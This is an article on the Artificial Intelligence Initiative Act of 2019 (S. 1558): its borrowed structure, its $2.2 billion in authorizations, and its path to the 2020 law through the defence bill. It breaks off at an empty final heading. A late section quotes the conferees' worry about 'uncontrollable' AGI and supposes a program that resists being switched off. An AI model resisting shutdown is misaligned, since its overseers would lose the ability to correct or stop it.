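# The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2019 (S. 1558)

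## Why did three senators propose a national AI initiative in 2019, and where did their text come from?

The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act was a United States Senate bill that would have created a national programme of research on artificial intelligence (AI), an office to coordinate it, work on technical standards and a set of research centres, at a cost of about $2.2 billion over five years. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, introduced it as S. 1558 on 21 May 2019 with Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. The Senate referred it that day to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2019), a page from a service that tracks legislation, lists the referral as the last action and the bill's status as dead. On 1 January 2021, a law on much the same plan, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative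 Act of 2020, was enacted as a division of the annual defence bill. Senator Heinrich's office, on its *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page, now counts the 2019 bill among those that became law. Whether the bill deserves that credit depends on how much of its text survived in the later law and how much of that text originated with the senators.

### How Congress creates a programme and pays for it

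A senator's bill goes first to the committee that covers its subject. The committee can hold hearings on the bill, amend it and send it to the full Senate for a vote, or it can do nothing, as happens with most bills. A bill lapses if the Senate and the House of Representatives have not both passed it by the end of the two-year Congress.

Congress must pass a second law, an appropriation, to fund a programme it has authorized. The authorization permits the programme and sets a spending level for it, usually with the words "there are authorized to be appropriated" and a sum for each fiscal year (the federal budget year, which starts on 1 October). The members who write appropriations may then provide all, part or none of that sum. Passing S. 1558 would therefore have authorized $2.2 billion without providing any of it.

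The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and spending levels for the military. Congress has passed one every year for about six decades, and members try to attach other bills to it because it is so likely to pass. Portman (2023), in *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, recalled that many of the AI proposals he and Heinrich had backed became law that way.

Four federal bodies appear in every version of the text. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), in the White House, advises the president on science and coordinates research across agencies, but has no large research budget of its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. The Department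 of Energy runs the national laboratories, which own some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. When two congressmen proposed a House bill on AI in April 2019, the news site Suburban Chicagoland printed their announcement, which assigned work that fit these roles. NIST would write standards for evaluating algorithms, Energy would build computing systems, and the NSF would pay for research centres and education.

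### An executive order without a budget

President Donald Trump announced a national AI initiative three months before the Senate bill, in the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), signed on 11 February. He told the heads of agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority in their budget proposals and to "budget an amount" appropriate to that priority. Each year, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they were to list the programmes this covered and estimate the spending on each. NIST had 180 days to write a plan for federal work on AI standards. Other instructions concerned access to government data and computing power, training, and guidance for regulators. A Select Committee of agency officials, under the National Science and Technology Council, would coordinate the initiative. All of the order was "subject to the availability of appropriations".

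Critics objected to the initiative's lack of new funding. Vanian (2019) made this complaint in *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money*, published in Fortune on the day of the signing. Cornillie collected several more criticisms for Bloomberg Government in *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*. Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, could not find "a single cent in new funding". Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, predicted that the initiative would probably fail without additional money for research, training and infrastructure. China, by contrast, had pledged to raise its AI research spending tenfold and to lead the world by 2030, Cornillie noted. The American government had not published an estimate of what its agencies spent on AI. Bloomberg Government counted about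 $592 million in unclassified AI contracts for fiscal year 2018.

The administration replied that appropriating money was up to Congress, O'Brien (2019) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*. This is correct as constitutional law and weakens the criticism somewhat, since no executive order can appropriate money, but a president can ask Congress for it. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told Cornillie that to be "transformative" the strategy needed a request to Congress for more research funding, which it lacked. Whoever was at fault, the next step was up to Congress.

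### The caucus and the sponsors' case

In the *Heinrich Statement On The American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), issued by his office on the day of the order, Heinrich welcomed the administration's announcement "to invest more" in AI research, although the order contained no new funds. He also announced that he and Portman were forming a Senate AI Caucus. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest and, unlike a committee, cannot advance a bill. Heinrich launched the AI caucus on 12 March 2019 in an Armed Services subcommittee, according to his office's *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence Caucus In The U.S. Senate* (2019). In 2023, Portman wrote that he and Heinrich founded it because the Senate needed its own expertise and leadership on AI, without which the country risked letting other nations develop the technology first. Defense Daily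 reported that S. 1558 was the caucus's first piece of legislation.

Heinrich made the case for the bill to reporters on 21 May, beginning with China. He said its rise in AI "poses a grave danger to an ethical, global adoption of standards" and pointed to Chinese use of AI for mass surveillance. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose $2.2 Billion to Advance AI Over the Next Five Years* (2019) quotes him as warning that such uses would spread around the globe unless the United States stepped up its efforts at home. AI Business' *US Senate Introduces $2.2bn AI Initiative Act* (2019) carries a more general warning from his written statement, that principles of ethics, safety and privacy are at risk everywhere if Americans defer to other nations in developing AI.

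Research funding is linked to surveillance abroad through technical standards, the shared specifications to which companies build their products. A country whose engineers write the standard for facial recognition, for example, has considerable influence over what buyers elsewhere come to regard as normal. Other senators had the same worry that month. *Menendez, Warner Urge Trump Admin Not to Cede Leadership* (2019), from Senator Mark Warner's office, records that on 13 May Bob Menendez and Mark Warner pressed the secretary of state to make sure that the United States led in setting international rules for AI. In a later letter, published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2020), Warner, Portman and others accused China and companies close to its ruling party of using the International Telecommunication Union, a standards body, to spread standards for advanced surveillance technology.

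Heinrich did not expect the bill's $2.2 billion to match Chinese spending. "We will never compete with China from a federal spending level," he told reporters. He put his hopes in "targeted investments" and an environment that favoured both innovation and ethical conduct. According to Defense Daily, he expected the bill to complement the White House's efforts by supplying resources and "a level of coordination that does not currently exist".

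The claim about resources holds up, though an authorization only permits funding and does not provide it. The claim about coordination is weaker. Trump's order had named a coordinating body, and the bill would have let the director of OSTP "establish or designate" an interagency committee, so the director could have picked the existing one. The bill would have added a standing office with a director, and a basis in statute that a later president could not revoke alone. Its text never mentions China. Although the sponsors made a geopolitical argument for it, it was a fairly conventional research bill, and the origins of its text explain why.

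### A plan borrowed from quantum research

On 21 December 2018, Trump signed the *National Quantum Initiative Act* (2018), which set up a federal programme for quantum information science, the use of quantum physics to store, transmit, process or measure information. On 10 April 2019, Dan Lipinski, a Democrat from Illinois, and Tom Reed, a Republican from New York, introduced the *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act* (2019), or GrAITR Act, in the House as H.R. 2202. S. 1558 followed in the Senate six weeks later. The tables of contents of all three follow the same plan, with the same section numbers.

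| Part | Quantum act (December 2018) | GrAITR Act (April 2019) | 2019 bill (May 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 101 | National Quantum Initiative Program | National Artificial Intelligence Initiative | National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Initiative |
| Section 102 | Coordination office | Coordination office | Coordination office |
| Section 103 | Interagency subcommittee | Interagency committee | Interagency committee |
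| Section 104 | Advisory committee | Advisory committee | Advisory committee |
| Section 105 | Expiry after 11 years | None | Study of the AI workforce |
| Title II | NIST | NIST | NIST |
| Title III | NSF, with two to five centres | NSF, with up to five centres | NSF, with up to five centres |
| Title IV | Energy, with two to five centres | Energy, with up to five centres | Energy, with up to five centres |

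The two AI bills also share wording with the quantum act. The quantum act requires the coordination office to "promote access to and early application of the technologies, innovations, and expertise" that come out of the programme. The GrAITR Act has the identical phrase, and the Senate bill has a lightly edited version. All three require a five-year strategic plan within a year and another after six years. Both AI bills list the quantum act's eight agencies for the interagency body in the same order, then add the National Institutes of Health. All three also require the Energy Department to avoid duplicating the work of its Nanoscale Science Research Centers, a provision that suits quantum devices better than AI.

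However, the quantum act was a modest model for funding. Congress told NIST to allocate up to $80 million a year from fiscal year 2019 to 2023, the NSF up to $10 million a year for each centre, and Energy up to $25 million a year for each of its own. With all ten centres running, that makes up to $1.275 billion over five years. But the agencies had to take all of it from funds they already received or would otherwise receive. Critics of Trump's AI order complained that it required agencies to rearrange their budgets, and that complaint largely applied to the quantum act as well.

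Lipinski and Reed went further and wrote authorizations into the GrAITR Act: $90 million a year for NIST, $10 million a year for each NSF centre and $225 million a year for the Department of Energy, all for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The Energy figure also appears to come from the quantum act. Section 401 reserves at least $100 million of it for the department's general AI research programme, which leaves at most $125 million for centres, exactly enough for five at the quantum act's $25 million each.

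### The $1.6 billion that does not add up

The two congressmen announced their bill as an investment of $1.6 billion over ten years. Neither number fits the text. The authorizations run for five years, and the yearly figures, which also appear in AIP's *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act*, a tracker page from the American Institute of Physics, come to more than $1.6 billion:

- NIST: $90 million × 5 years = $450 million
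- NSF: $10 million × 5 centres × 5 years = $250 million
- Energy: $225 million × 5 years = $1,125 million

The total is $1.825 billion. Section 401 does not explain the gap, because its $100 million is a minimum within Energy's $225 million and adds nothing to the sum. Leaving out the NSF centres gives $1.575 billion, which rounds to the announced figure, and counting Energy's money for four years instead of five gives exactly $1.6 billion. Either could explain the difference, or the announcement may have used figures from an earlier draft, but Lipinski and Reed did not show their calculation. The "10 years" may come from the two successive five-year plans, or from the option to renew each centre for a second five years.

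### From the House bill to the Senate bill

The senators drew on the House text, most visibly where they corrected it. The GrAITR Act requires the interagency committee to set priorities consistent with "the goals in section 3", but section 3 contains only definitions. The reference was probably copied from the quantum act, where section 3 contains the law's purposes. The GrAITR Act also assigns the strategic plan to the outside advisers, in a subsection that otherwise concerns the interagency committee. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), in the draft that Heinrich posted on his website, corrects both errors. Its priorities refer to section 101, and its interagency committee writes the plan. Elsewhere the senators kept the House wording almost unchanged, including the opening statement that several federal committees were doing overlapping work on AI and that a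 simpler structure would be better. They kept the definition of machine learning word for word but replaced the House definition of AI with a five-part one that Congress had enacted in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

People at the time treated S. 1558 and the House's GrAITR Act (H.R. 2202) as a pair. In *Statement of Support for the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, Joshua New called the House bill a companion, meaning a matching bill that lets both chambers work on a proposal at once. He endorsed the Senate bill for the Center for Data Innovation in nearly the same sentences he had used for the GrAITR Act in April. But Heinrich told reporters in May that Lipinski was still "working on" companion legislation, which suggests that Heinrich did not regard H.R. 2202 as the finished counterpart. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* page lists the two bills as related.

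The Senate and House bills differed most over money. The senators raised the yearly figures for Energy and for each NSF centre but cut NIST's from $90 million to $40 million, which was strange given how insistently they had warned about standards. Unlike the House bill, however, theirs also had NIST coordinate engagement with international standards bodies to secure American leadership there. This clause is the closest the bill comes to Heinrich's argument about China.

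## What would the bill have done, and how was the $2.2 billion made up?

S. 1558, as Congress printed it, has twelve sections. The first three contain the title, a statement of purpose and the definitions. The next five set up the initiative, its office, its two committees and a workforce study, and the last four assign work to NIST, the NSF and the Department of Energy. Almost all of the bill's instructions are for federal officials.

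### Which systems counted as AI

Under the bill, "artificial intelligence" includes:

1. any artificial system that works in varying and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data;
2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
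3. a system whose designers meant it to think or act like a human, neural networks among them;
4. a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
5. a system that acts rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals by perceiving, reasoning and deciding.

The bill's definition of AI comes from section 238(g) of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, where it was a stopgap for the Defense Department. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the government had no official definition of AI in January 2019, and section 238 gave the secretary of defense until August to produce one. The GrAITR Act had a shorter definition, covering machines that "behave in ways commonly thought to require intelligence", so what counted as AI would depend on opinion at the time.

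In Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Mark Dalton of the think tank R Street criticises the five-part version of the definition. Dalton thinks it could cover basic statistical models and rule-based software, and it sets no threshold for terms such as "significant human oversight". An agency could relabel ordinary computing projects as AI to win funds. That is a risk in a spending bill, but vagueness would do more damage in a law that penalised companies. S. 1558 used the definition only to set out what federal programmes should study and support.

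### An office and two committees

The Coordination Office would have had a smaller role than its name suggests. The director of OSTP was to establish it, or designate an existing office, and appoint its head. The office would have given administrative and technical support to the outside advisers and publicised their findings. It would also have answered questions from universities, companies, states and citizens about federal AI work, and helped agencies and businesses make early use of the results. The Interagency Committee, made up of the agencies themselves, was to coordinate the agencies. Nothing in the bill placed the office above that committee, although Nextgov described the office as leading the government's efforts with help from two advisory committees.

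The bill also gave the office no budget, leaving it to run on "interagency funding", meaning contributions from other agencies. Within 90 days of enactment, OSTP would have had to tell Congress how much the office needed, whether existing mechanisms could supply it, and what its director had done to keep the funding stable. Congress would have learned of a shortage quickly, but the bill offered no remedy for one. The senators took this arrangement from the House bill almost unchanged.

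The GrAITR Act names the secretary of energy and the directors of NIST and the NSF as joint chairs of the Interagency Committee. The senators added the director of OSTP as a fourth chair. This was sensible because the three original chairs ran agencies that would have received money under the bill, and OSTP would have received none. Four equal chairs could still have deadlocked, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

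The committee would have coordinated research and education programmes, set priorities, assessed the initiative's infrastructure needs and looked for chances to cooperate with allies. It would have had no power to move money between agencies. Its main product would have been the strategic plan, with one five-year plan due a year after enactment and a second due six years after enactment. These deadlines fit poorly with the bill's funding, which covered only fiscal years 2020 to 2024. If Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2019, the first plan could have arrived after the first year's money was spent, and the second would have covered years for which the bill authorized no funding.

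The Advisory Committee differed more from its House counterpart. Lipinski and Reed's bill let the director of OSTP choose the members. The Senate bill gave that choice to the director of the NSF, who had to consult OSTP and seek public input. It also barred representatives of the AI industry from holding more than half the seats, a limit the House bill didn't have. Data Center Dynamics reported that half the members would come from industry, but half was only the maximum. The Senate bill had the advisers report their views to the Interagency Committee as well as to OSTP.

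The advisers were to judge whether the initiative was making progress, whether its funding was well balanced, and whether it dealt adequately with ethical, legal, environmental and workforce concerns. Their first report had no firm deadline, because both bills make it due within four years of "the most recent assessment" but set no date for the first assessment. Both bills also exempt the committee from the general rule that federal advisory committees lapse after two years unless renewed.

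### The workforce study

Section 105 called for a study of how the country produces AI researchers, specialists and users, and what would increase their number, quality and diversity. Within 60 days of enactment, the Coordination Office was to seek a contract for the study with a federally funded research and development centre, a research organisation that a university, company or nonprofit runs mainly for the government. The GrAITR Act has no equivalent section, and the American Institute of Physics called this the main difference between the bills apart from funding levels.

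The contract would have required the centre to work with the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to describe needs and job openings "by State and by region". The centre would also have had to consult unions, apprenticeship programmes, local workforce boards and colleges that serve minority students. The secretary of labor would have published a yearly report on job creation in the AI field for as long as the contract ran.

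The text does not require a count of the jobs that AI destroys. The AI JOBS Act, a House bill from later in 2019, would have required an analysis of which groups were vulnerable to displacement, according to Omaar's *AI Legislation in 2019*. Section 105 also sets no deadline for the study and provides no money for it, so an office with no budget of its own would have had to pay for it.

### Work for three agencies

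NIST was to support the measurements and standards that companies need to bring AI applications to market. It could write standards itself or help the private bodies that write them by consensus. It was also to form research consortia with universities, companies and national laboratories. The senators added an instruction to modernise the infrastructure for benchmarking, the comparison of AI systems on common tests.

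NIST would have had to begin meeting with outside experts within a year. Possible topics included cybersecurity, the explainability and trustworthiness of algorithms, and a shared vocabulary for the field. A report to Congress would have been due after two years. The clause on American leadership in international standards appears only in the list of purposes for these meetings, and it would have given NIST no new authority abroad.

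Several summaries described a more specific task for NIST. *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (AI-IA)* (2019), an alert from the law firm Akin Gump, says NIST would have had to identify metrics for the effectiveness of algorithms and the quality of training data. Omaar and Nextgov reported much the same, but Section 201 never mentions training data. The three accounts are so alike that they are probably based on a summary from the sponsors.

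The bill would have given the NSF two jobs. The first was to run a general programme of research and education on AI and "artificial intelligence engineering", covering the accountability of algorithms, bias in training data, forecasts of future capabilities, and the effects of AI on society. The NSF was also to improve AI teaching from primary school to career retraining and widen researchers' access to computing, including cloud services. It could pay for traineeships for graduate students who were American nationals or permanent residents.

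Its second job was to award grants for up to five research and education centres. At least one had to focus mainly on bringing AI into primary and secondary schools, as in the House bill. The senators also required at least one to be at a minority-serving institution. Scherer, Lotito and Paretti gave historically black colleges as an example in *Bipartisan Bill Would Create Artificial Intelligence Strategy for U.S. Workforce*, a note for employers from the law firm Littler. But the bill's definition lists seven kinds of institution and leaves out historically black colleges, apparently by oversight, so they would have had to qualify under another heading, such as "Predominantly Black Institution".

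The House's GrAITR Act would have let a private company apply alone to run a centre, but S. 1558 would have let it take part only in a consortium with a university, a nonprofit or a state or local government (or, for the Department of Energy's centres, a national laboratory). Every applicant to the NSF under S. 1558 would also have had to explain how its centre would consider the ethics of developing AI and of collecting data.

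Under Section 302, the director of the NSF would have awarded the grants for these centres. Press accounts often named the wrong body. Data Center Dynamics assigned all five centres to NIST, along with $100 million, and said one would be devoted to algorithmic bias, but research on bias belonged to the NSF's general programme. Scherer and colleagues put the centres under the Coordination Office.

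The bill would have required the Department of Energy to run its own research and development programme, build computing hardware and software for it, and share these with academic, government and private researchers "to the extent practicable". Akin Gump wrote that private users would pay their share of the costs, but the bill's text does not include this condition. The senators added a public website listing training programmes for AI jobs.

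The Department of Energy could also fund up to five centres, though the wording is weaker than for the NSF, saying only that the secretary "may" award the grants. If the secretary did, at least one had to go to a national security laboratory of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The GrAITR Act had no such requirement. Two of the three such laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, are headquartered in New Mexico, Heinrich's state. The bill exempted this grant from the competitive review that applied to the others. A laboratory with large computers and staff cleared for secret work is a reasonable host for an AI centre, but the exemption is harder to justify on scientific grounds.

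### Adding up the $2.2 billion

The total comes from three yearly figures, each for fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

| Agency | Calculation for the 2019 bill | 2019 bill | GrAITR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | $40 million × 5 years | $200 million | $450 million |
| NSF centres | $20 million × 5 centres × 5 years | $500 million | $250 million |
| Energy | $300 million × 5 years | $1,500 million | $1,125 million |
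| Total | | $2,200 million | $1,825 million |

The senators moved $250 million over the five years from NIST to the NSF centres, so the whole $375 million net increase over the House bill went to the Department of Energy.

The NSF figure is the least certain. It assumes five centres, all funded from the start of fiscal year 2020, which began just over four months after the senators introduced the bill. The NSF could have met both minimum requirements with a single centre for school education at a minority-serving institution. That would have cost $100 million and reduced the total to $1.8 billion.

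The NIST and Energy sections use the standard formula, "authorized to be appropriated", but for the NSF the bill provides that each centre's yearly amount "shall be $20,000,000". Read strictly, this fixes the size of a grant without authorizing separate money to pay for it. The explicit authorizations total $1.7 billion. The bill attached no sum to the NSF's general research programme, so the agency would have had to pay for it from its ordinary budget.

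These were large grants by the NSF's standards. When the NSF and the Department of Agriculture announced seven AI institutes in August 2020, each was to receive about $20 million over five years, according to AIhub's *New AI research institutes announced in USA* (2020). S. 1558 set that amount for a single year.

The bill's $300 million a year for the Department of Energy would have covered everything in the department's section, from computers to the website. Scherer and colleagues divided this by five and reported $60 million for each centre, but the bill does not specify how much of the money would go to the centres. The senators dropped the House bill's minimum of $100 million a year for the department's general programme.

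Adrian Bowles, an analyst at Aragon Research, called Energy's share "shocking". In *A Critical Look at The US Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, he correctly put it at 68 per cent and pointed out that nothing in the Energy section explains it. He misread other figures, giving the NSF centres $100 million over five years instead of each year and spreading the $2.2 billion over ten years, but these mistakes don't undermine his main complaint. The most likely reason for Energy's share is the cost of large computers, but the sponsors did not give a reason in the text. Bowles wanted the Interagency Committee to recommend allocations as needs became clear. Under the bill, the outside advisers would have assessed the balance of funding, but only Congress could have changed the authorized amounts.

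The bill would have authorized an average of $440 million a year. Agencies requested nearly $1 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020, according to VentureBeat's *White House announces creation of AI and quantum research institutes*. If Congress had appropriated the full amount on top of that, spending would have risen by more than 40%. But Congress could have counted existing AI projects towards the authorized level, so the money would not necessarily have been additional. Nextgov wrote that Energy would receive an "extra" $1.5 billion, while the American Institute of Physics more cautiously calls the bill's figures recommended funding levels.

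### Safety research, but no rules for developers

The bill's provisions on safety are brief. The president was to support efforts to create metrics for the "safety, security, and reliability" of AI applications, and to have agencies identify and minimise inappropriate bias in data and algorithms. The NSF would have supported "qualitative and quantitative forecasting of future capabilities and applications", and the outside advisers were to follow trends in the technology, including forecasts. The House bill already contained all of these provisions in nearly the same words.

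Forecasting was an unusual subject for a research bill and could have been valuable, since officials who want to prepare for new capabilities need some idea of when to expect them. But the forecasting work fell under the NSF's general programme, which had no sum attached. The metrics had no budget line either, although NIST could have spent some of its $40 million a year on them.

S. 1558 would have placed no duties on companies that develop AI, such as testing systems, reporting accidents or obtaining licences, and it contains no penalties. Outside the government, only those who applied for its grants or took its contracts would have had obligations. By contrast, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a regulatory proposal that Omaar includes in the same list of 2019 bills, would have required large companies that hold a great deal of personal data to assess their automated decision systems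 for bias and privacy risks.

### How people received the bill

Most published reaction was favourable, and much of it came from groups that wanted more federal research. New, of the Center for Data Innovation, called earlier support for AI research "lackluster" and praised the bill's "clear, concrete steps". That phrase describes the deadlines and grants better than the Coordination Office, which would have started with a report on how to fund it.

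In *SIA Applauds Effort to Establish National Strategy for AI* (2019), the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, urged Congress to pass the bill and repeated its call for basic research on AI hardware. S. 1558 would have met that request only in part. It would have had the Department of Energy build computing hardware and the NSF help develop it for researchers, but it set aside no money for research on new kinds of chips.

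Scherer and colleagues called the bill "by far the boldest and most promising step" yet towards a national AI strategy. But they warned employers that the government would be starting several years behind other countries even if the bill passed, and that the bill allocated nothing for the "greatly expanded vocational education and training programs" employers would need.

The complaint about lateness is partly fair. The United States already had a national plan for AI research, dating from 2016, and the government updated it in June 2019, as HFES's *Snapshot Federal Conversations in Artificial Intelligence* describes. Federal agencies were also already funding a good deal of AI research. But no law gave the plan a permanent office or a multi-year spending level, and S. 1558 would have provided both.

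The bill's text supports the critics on training. Career retraining is among the aims of both the initiative and the NSF's education work. The workforce study would have gathered advice on apprenticeships, the Department of Energy's website would have listed courses, and the NSF centres would have had to support "long-term and short-term workforce development". But no section authorizes a fund for vocational training. Supporters, including New, still described the $2.2 billion as an investment to build an "AI-ready workforce". More than two thirds of it would have gone to the Department of Energy, whose only specific instruction on job training was to maintain the website.

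## How did a bill that never left committee lead to a law?

The Senate Commerce Committee took no recorded action on S. 1558 after receiving it in May 2019. AI was not yet high on the committee's agenda. *Policy Update National AI RD Strategic Plan*, a briefing from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, said the committee had "not yet examined the issue in earnest", while the House Science Committee was already interested in the social and ethical side of AI. The bill's two lead sponsors, Heinrich and Portman, were also badly placed to press for a hearing because neither sat on the Commerce Committee (Schatz did), so they tried to bypass the committee.

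### The amendment of June 2019

Heinrich filed the text of S. 1558 as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, with Portman and Schatz as cosponsors. In *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*, published by his office, he argued that AI would have "national security implications" and repeated his warning about China, this time citing its surveillance of the Uighur minority. The amendment would add the bill as a new Title XVII at the end of division A, the part of the NDAA that covers the Defense Department.

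Heinrich almost certainly filed the amendment between 21 May, when he introduced S. 1558, and 27 June. According to the tracking service Bill Sponsor, the Senate agreed on 27 June to a substitute for the defence bill, an amendment that replaces a bill's whole text. The Congressional Record (2019) for 13 June lists more than 220 amendments that senators submitted to the defence bill that day. Two came from Heinrich alone, but the list gives no subjects. The amendments were "ordered to lie on the table", so the Senate would consider one only if somebody called it up. Most amendments filed this way never get a vote.

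The final bill did not include the AI amendment. The Senate approved the bill by 86 votes to 8 on 17 December 2019, and the law that Trump signed three days later created no national AI initiative.

Heinrich had more success with a military proposal. The Senate Armed Services Committee, on which he sat, adopted his Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act, a 15 May 2019 bill to create a career track for computer scientists in the military. *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich Highlights FY20 National Defense Authorization Act*, his office's list of the provisions he had secured, puts it first. The two proposals probably fared differently because of committee jurisdiction. The Armed Services Committee could approve a military career track on its own authority, but a programme for the NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy falls to other committees, whose leaders by custom have to agree before the defence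 bill takes up their subject. The Commerce Committee had barely looked at AI, so it was unlikely to agree within a few weeks.

### The House writes a new bill

The *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (H.R. 6216) was introduced in the House on 12 March 2020. Its lead sponsors were Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. The House referred the bill to their committee, so it started with support that S. 1558 had lacked.

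Jerry McNerney, Pete Olson, Randy Weber and Dan Lipinski joined them, making three Democrats and three Republicans. Lipinski had introduced the GrAITR Act, which the senators drew on in 2019, so the House drafters could have arrived at a similar plan through him without consulting the Senate bill. On the other hand, section 105 of their bill included a workforce study, which was also in S. 1558 but not in the GrAITR Act.

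H.R. 6216 also made a fuller case for itself than S. 1558 had. It has nine findings, most of them about obstacles to good research:

- the government "lacks clear understanding" of what AI can do and how it might affect society;
- academic, federal and many private researchers have limited access to good data, computing power and realistic places to test systems;
- nobody has adequate standards for judging an AI system before or after its release;
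- existing funding does little to encourage large projects that cross disciplines;
- the field is failing to keep its researchers and to support teachers.

These findings and the bill's list of purposes refer to American leadership and "trustworthy" AI but do not mention China. By the end of the year, the Act's supporters were using the word "trustworthy" very often.

### A civilian programme in a defence bill

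On 1 July 2020, the House Armed Services Committee met to amend its defence bill for fiscal year 2021. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat who also sat on the House Science Committee, offered an amendment to create a national AI initiative. The Science Committee later confirmed that she had based the amendment on H.R. 6216.

The House Armed Services Committee listed Horn's amendment as number 394, in a package of 53 amendments. Members vote on such a package as a whole, which suits uncontroversial proposals. The package also included requests for briefings on ammunition that travels underwater in a bubble of gas and on vaccines against botulinum and plague, as well as two amendments based on recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018 to advise it on AI and defence. Horn's proposal was by far the largest civilian item on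 the list, though this was hardly clear from its one-line description.

The defence bill attracted the House members, as it had the senators a year earlier, because Congress was almost certain to pass it. On its own, H.R. 6216 would have needed floor time in both chambers during an election year and a pandemic. It would probably also have had to pass through the Senate committee that had not acted on S. 1558. Congress also passed other AI proposals as parts of larger bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* lists at least four laws with AI provisions from that Congress, and one of them, the AI in Government Act, passed as part of a year-end spending law.

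A better argument than convenience for putting the initiative in a defence bill was that the Defense Department was already a large user and funder of AI, and civilian and military researchers could learn from each other's work. H.R. 6216 as introduced gave the department a seat on the Interagency Committee but left its head out of the "agency heads" who would carry out the initiative. The final law went further in involving the department, evidently because it was part of a defence bill. One of the law's four purposes, as listed by Inside Global Tech, a blog on technology law, is to coordinate AI research among the civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. H.R. 6216 instead had the purpose of maximising the benefits of AI "for all American people".

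The House passed its defence bill later in July with the initiative inside.

Some of S. 1558's text may also have been reused in the America LEADS Act (S. 4629), a broad bill on competition with China that Senate Democrats introduced on 17 September 2020. LegiScan lists S. 4629 as related to S. 1558, but it gives the same label to the GrAITR Act, which differs from S. 1558 in many details, so the label does not establish how much text the bills share. The Senate referred S. 4629 to the Foreign Relations Committee and took no further action, so that bill cannot have carried the 2019 text into law.

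### The conference and its twenty committees

When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, members from both meet in a conference to negotiate a single text. Each chamber must then accept or reject that text as a whole. The conferees also publish a joint explanatory statement, which describes where each provision came from and what they meant by it.

According to *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation advances toward becoming law* (2020), by the law firm DLA Piper, the statement for fiscal year 2021 records that only the House version contained the AI initiative and that the Senate accepted it with changes. The three sponsors of S. 1558 therefore had no text of their own in the Senate's bill, and negotiations started from the House's text. The result became Division E, which takes up 63 pages of the 4,517-page bill.

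Those 63 pages required "painstaking negotiations and bipartisan sign-off from nearly 20 committees", according to *Landmark artificial intelligence legislation should become law* (2020), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The range of subjects in Division E helps explain the number. It assigns work to the NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy, sets up an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and orders a study of AI's effects on workers. It also requires the commerce secretary to consult the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the secretaries of defense, energy and state about the Advisory Committee. Many of these subjects belong to different committees in each chamber, and any of those committees could have objected.

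The number of committees reflects how finely Congress divides its work at least as much as how far AI would reach into society, which is how CNAS interpreted it. The number also helps explain why a bill from the leaders of one committee succeeded where an amendment filed on the Senate floor had failed. Johnson and Lucas had about nine months between introducing H.R. 6216 and the final votes to get the other committees' consent, and they could negotiate over text that was already in the House bill. When the House passed the conference report, they first thanked their colleagues on the Senate Commerce Committee, which had not acted on S. 1558 but had helped with its successor.

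### "Self-aware or uncontrollable"

The conferees also set out what they wanted the initiative to achieve. In the passage that DLA Piper reproduces, they wrote that AI could transform every sector of the economy, and that the government should use the initiative to secure the benefits of trustworthy AI while preventing people from creating or using systems that "behave in ways that cause harm". They then named four kinds of system that might do so:

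- high-risk systems too fragile to withstand adversarial attacks, which are inputs that someone has designed to make a system fail;
- high-risk systems that harm the privacy or security of users or the public;
- "artificial general intelligence systems that become self-aware or uncontrollable";
- systems that unlawfully discriminate against people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability.

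Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Its appearance here is unusual for 2020, when Congress's discussions of AI were mostly about jobs, bias, surveillance and competition. The closest S. 1558 came was a provision for forecasting future capabilities.

The phrase is imprecise, however, because a system could be self-aware or uncontrollable without being both. A program without self-awareness could still resist being switched off, and that would be the more urgent problem for a government. The conferees did not explain either word or say how anyone would recognise such a system.

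The passage has little legal weight. An explanatory statement can guide officials and judges interpreting a law, but it does not impose duties. The conferees referred to "preventing the creation" of harmful systems, but the initiative consisted of research, coordination and voluntary standards, and it gave no official the power to stop a company from building anything. The statement is good evidence that someone in the negotiations worried about losing control of advanced AI and that the others were willing to sign a text that included this concern.

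### Veto and override

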